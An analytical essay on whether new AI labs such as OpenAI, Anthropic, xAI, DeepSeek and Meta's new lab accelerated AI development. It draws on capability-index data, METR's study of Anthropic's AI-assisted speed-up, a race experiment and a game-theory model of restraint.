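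Google's haste after ChatGPT's release is the clearest case of a competitor making an incumbent less careful. But OpenAI had existed for seven years by then, so its entry into the field can't alone explain that haste. ChatGPT had quickly become very popular, and Microsoft was putting OpenAI's technology into its search engine, which threatened Google's main source of income.

### Anthropic's unreleased chatbot

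Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 to build a lab that put safety first. Several of them had worked on GPT-3, so their departure may have slowed OpenAI at first. They trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic later wrote that it hadn't wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

Anthropic's restraint may not have had the intended effect. The Atlantic reported that OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If that is right, Anthropic helped start the commercial race without releasing anything, because OpenAI couldn't tell whether Anthropic was about to release one. Altman still describes the labs' situation this way. NPR reported that in the week Anthropic listed, he spoke of a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called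 it "a bad thing". However, OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 and would probably have released a chatbot within months anyway.

Anthropic took three years to reach the top of the index. Its Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI, which had not set a new record for a year, regained the lead about six weeks later with an updated GPT-4. The update looks like a response to Claude 3 Opus, but OpenAI may have planned it anyway, and the two models' scores differ by less than a point.

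### xAI, DeepSeek and Meta's new laboratory

The table compares several newcomers' models with the best model at the time, using Epoch AI's published scores and dates. It includes Meta, which has done AI research since 2013, because the company rebuilt its AI effort in 2025.

| Model | Date | Score | Record until then | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 2 | July 2023 | 119.2 | 125.8 (GPT-4) | −6.6 |
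| Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 125.8 (GPT-4) | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek's R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | 142.3 (OpenAI's o1) | −3.0 |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 132.7 | 142.3 (o1) | −9.6 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | 148.8 (OpenAI's o3-pro) | −1.3 |

The record has lately risen by about 15 points a year, so a gap of three points is worth roughly ten weeks.

Musk announced xAI in July 2023 and said it would try to "understand the true nature of the universe". He argued that an AI which cared about the truth would find humanity too interesting to destroy. In 2024 xAI built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips in about four months. The Information reported that Altman worried Microsoft was supplying servers too slowly for OpenAI to stay ahead of xAI. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion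 on data centres. OpenAI and Microsoft were already discussing a $100 billion data centre of the same name before the Memphis site became public, which suggests that Stargate was not simply a reaction to xAI. xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report and published one only the next month.

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that he wants to build AGI and that curiosity matters more to him than quick profit. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and explained how the model was trained. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, and Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

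OpenAI released its next model, o3-mini, on 31 January. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have brought the release forward, because Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 appeared, that it was about two weeks away. OpenAI did soon show users more of its models' reasoning. The big technology companies also announced higher spending early that year, but Microsoft had published its $80 billion plan on 3 January, before R1.

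Meta's main visible effect on its rivals was to make researchers more expensive. In June 2025, after Llama 4 disappointed its users, Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, and hired Scale's chief executive to run the new lab. He said he wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence". Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", and the company raised pay.

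There is some evidence that testing times fell over the same period. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, while one tester had six months for GPT-4. People involved blamed competition. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient, which is surely true to some extent. But OpenAI was competing with Google and Anthropic as well as with xAI and DeepSeek, so the newcomers can be only partly responsible.

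Safe Superintelligence has had less effect on its rivals' releases. Ilya Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and said it would build only a safe superintelligence and that its work would be protected from short-term commercial pressure. It raised $1 billion that September and a reported $2 billion in April 2025, but has released little. No incumbent is known to have released a model earlier because of it. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company and then hired Gross.

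In these cases, the incumbents reacted most strongly to a popular product or to a model close to their own. They don't seem to have reacted more to founders who wanted money, but there is no good test of that, because hardly any founders of frontier labs have called profit the main purpose.

### What the capability index shows

The best score on Epoch AI's index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI also found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, from October 2024 in METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete.

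R1 and Meta's new lab came too late to have caused a change in April 2024. ChatGPT fits the timing better, because a lab that changes its plans may need a year or more to order chips and train a new model. Google's first record after ChatGPT came with Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, about eighteen months later. This timing is a reason to take seriously the idea that ChatGPT sped up development, but many other things happened in that time.

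The lead also changed more often. GPT-4 held it for about a year, and Epoch AI reports that no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder counts 17 lead changes between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

Those changes include labs beating their own records. In an earlier edition of the index, which runs to December 2025, one OpenAI model replaced another in five of the 12 changes after GPT-4. Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held the record in that period, so xAI, DeepSeek and Meta could have made the frontier move faster only through how the leaders responded to them.

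Short leads can also come from frequent releases. A lab that improves its models by 15 points a year could release a model every six months, each 7.5 points better than the last, or every seven weeks, each about two points better. The lead changes much more often in the second case, but progress is no faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked for this problem by drawing a straight line between one record and the next, and still found an acceleration.

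Small leads give labs a commercial reason to keep improving their models. Epoch AI finds that open models small enough to run on a home computer catch up with the frontier within about a year, so a lab that stopped would soon lose its advantage.

### Reasoning models, computing power and AI researchers

Reasoning models are the most obvious other explanation for the change in 2024. Labs trained them with much more reinforcement learning and let them use more computing power to answer each question. Epoch AI tested eight kinds of trend on four measures of capability. On three of them, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

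Partial figures from Epoch AI suggest the same conclusion. The best score among models without reasoning rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, or about 9.5 points a year. The best score among all models rose by about 8 points a year before the break and about 15 after it. So models without reasoning may have improved only a little faster than before, though the margins of error are large for such a short period. If competition had made the labs better at everything, progress in these models should have sped up more.

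The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and labs haven't trained them much for those conditions. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. This again suggests that the acceleration came from a change in training methods rather than a general increase in effort, although the fourth measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

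Growth in computing power could speed up AI progress only temporarily. Labs used little computing power for reinforcement learning at first, so they could increase that amount very quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of their computing power, it can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, therefore includes a scenario in which the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete returns from 3.5 months to seven by the end of 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, similarly thought that Anthropic's Mythos might owe its abilities to an unusually large increase in training compute that the company couldn't sustain.

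To look for the cause inside Anthropic, METR later studied the company's data on training, computing power and unreleased models from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and interviewed about 15 staff. It concluded that, on tasks with a clear goal, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the index, the estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

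METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of it came from using AI in research. If the rate of improvement has doubled and the 80% is right, Anthropic would have improved only about 20% faster than before without using AI in research. That leaves fairly little for the direct effect of competition.

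The AI worked mostly as an assistant. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had earlier estimated that AI at least doubled a researcher's output, based on how much code Anthropic's staff were producing, but others at METR disagreed. Even if he was right, doubling each researcher's output wouldn't necessarily double a lab's progress, because experiments also need chips.

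Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed about some of the findings. The result may also be too high, because the index favours tasks that a computer can mark and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

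METR's finding doesn't explain the acceleration of 2024, because its comparison begins in March of that year. It concerns a second acceleration, which began in late 2025, and thezvi quotes METR as saying that other causes probably also played a large part when it began. So the pace changed at least twice, and labs' use of AI in research can explain only the later change.

None of these explanations rules out competition as a deeper cause. Labs bought more chips partly because their rivals did, and OpenAI may have developed reasoning models sooner because Anthropic and Google were close behind. If so, subtracting the effect of reasoning models would also subtract part of the effect of competition. Researchers would need to know why each lab made these investments, and the index doesn't include that information.

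### What people did when they fell behind

An experiment can hold everything else constant, which the history of the industry can't. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. They played in pairs, each running an imaginary company that was developing a technology. In every round both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward by one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. They also earned points:

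| A player's choice | If the rival is safe | If the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When it ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. A winner who had always made the unsafe choice had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their points, depending on the version of the game. The chance was half that for a winner who had made the unsafe choice half the time.

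The prize made a small lead very valuable. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 60%, a player whose rival always chooses the safe option can expect 59 points by doing the same. If the player makes one unsafe choice instead, they finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize, with only a 6.7% chance of losing it, so they can expect about 103 points.

The experiment didn't confirm the researchers' hypotheses. People were just as unsafe when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general taste for risk didn't predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the strongest was the tendency to copy a rival. If both players had been safe in the previous round and were level, a rival's switch to unsafe development would raise by about 80% the odds that the player did the same.

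The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just been safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to be unsafe again. On this evidence, a lab is more likely to cut corners because a rival has done so than because it is behind.

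Every game had two players, so the experiment can't show what a third would have done. Accidents also hurt only the player who caused them, and nobody had more than a few pounds at stake.

### Money, leads and methods

A newcomer can affect the speed of AI development by bringing in more resources, narrowing the leader's advantage or spreading methods. It can have any one of these effects without the others, though people often treat them as one.

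A newcomer increases the industry's total resources only if it brings in money, chips or people that AI wouldn't otherwise have had. If it raises $10 billion, and its investors would have given $7 billion of that to existing labs, the industry gains $3 billion. If chipmakers are already selling everything they can make, most of the $3 billion will push up chip prices, at least until they build more factories. The best model may even improve more slowly for a while, because the newcomer takes researchers and chips away from the leading lab. xAI probably added more to total resources than the other newcomers did, since Musk could raise money from people who specifically wanted to back him.

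A shorter lead mainly affects when labs release their models and how long they test them. A lab might finish a model every January and test it until July. If a competitor gets close and the lab cuts testing to two months, it will release each model in March, four months earlier, but still only one a year. Testing falls by two thirds, while the rate of progress on an index like Epoch AI's stays the same. Earlier sales might pay for a better model next time, but that effect comes later and may be small. So newcomers could have made AI less safe even if they had no effect on the index. Google's release of Bard and OpenAI's shorter tests fit this pattern.

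Methods spread when labs publish their research, when staff change jobs and when anyone can download a model. This mostly helps the labs that are behind. DeepSeek gave its competitors a method for building reasoning models, and Meta presumably learned some of what its rivals knew by hiring their staff. But Google, which is not a newcomer, did more for its competitors by publishing the transformer than any newcomer has done since. It also isn't clear that methods now spread faster. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the gap between models anyone can download and the best closed ones was three months in October 2025 and slightly longer in 2026.

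Anthropic said it removed so much from METR's report partly to keep its methods from spreading. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that explaining the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also admitted that the information was commercially sensitive. A lab that enters the race but keeps its methods secret can avoid speeding up its rivals in this way, though it may still shorten their leads.

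### What would have happened without them

People who blame newcomers for speeding up AI assume that the incumbents would otherwise have stayed cautious. Their best example is Google, which had capable language models in 2021 but kept them from the public until ChatGPT put it under pressure to release them. Defenders of the newcomers think another company would soon have released a product like ChatGPT anyway. They can cite Meta, which had released a chatbot in August 2022, the start-up Character.AI, which opened its own to the public that September, and Anthropic, which had Claude ready.

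ChatGPT brought the race forward by at most the time another company would have taken to achieve a similar success. My guess is that this would have been closer to six months than to three years, since several companies had similar products, though none had caught on.

The effect of OpenAI's founding is harder to judge because it led to several other labs. Anthropic's founders and Sutskever came from OpenAI, and Musk started xAI after falling out with the people who ran OpenAI. Without OpenAI, those labs might never have existed, or the same people might have stayed at Google and done similar work there. Altman argued in 2015 that Google would build advanced AI anyway. Even if he was right, founding OpenAI may have made it happen sooner.

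A founder who says that others will build it anyway also assumes that her own decision won't change theirs. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* shows why this matters. Two players each decide whether to build a superintelligence. Winning is worth W, losing to the other player costs W, and a disaster costs both of them D. If q is the chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster, building alone is worth

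(1 − q)W − qD,

and if neither builds, both get 0. A player whose rival holds back will therefore hold back too if q is greater than W/(W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that means a q above 10%.

With W = 1, D = 9 and q = 15%, building alone is worth −0.5, so neither player wants to start. But if one builds, the other does better by joining in (−1.35) than by holding back (−2.2). Each player therefore does what she expects the other to do, like Fudenberg and Koh's firms at moderate levels of danger, and the belief that others will build anyway can be enough to make it true.

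The real industry is less favourable to restraint than this example. More than two labs are near the frontier, another can appear at any time, and holding back also means giving up the benefits of AI, which the example sets at zero. Someone who puts q at 5% would build regardless of what the other player did. Still, OpenAI reportedly hurried ChatGPT out because of a rumour about Anthropic, which suggests that labs respond to what they expect of each other, so a founder can't treat her competitors' plans as fixed.

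Internal documents could settle some of this. Google's plans from October 2022 would show whether it meant to release a chatbot the following year, and OpenAI's messages from that autumn would show how much the rumour mattered. Musk's lawsuit has already made public the emails in which OpenAI's founders discussed Google, so another court case may do the same for these documents.
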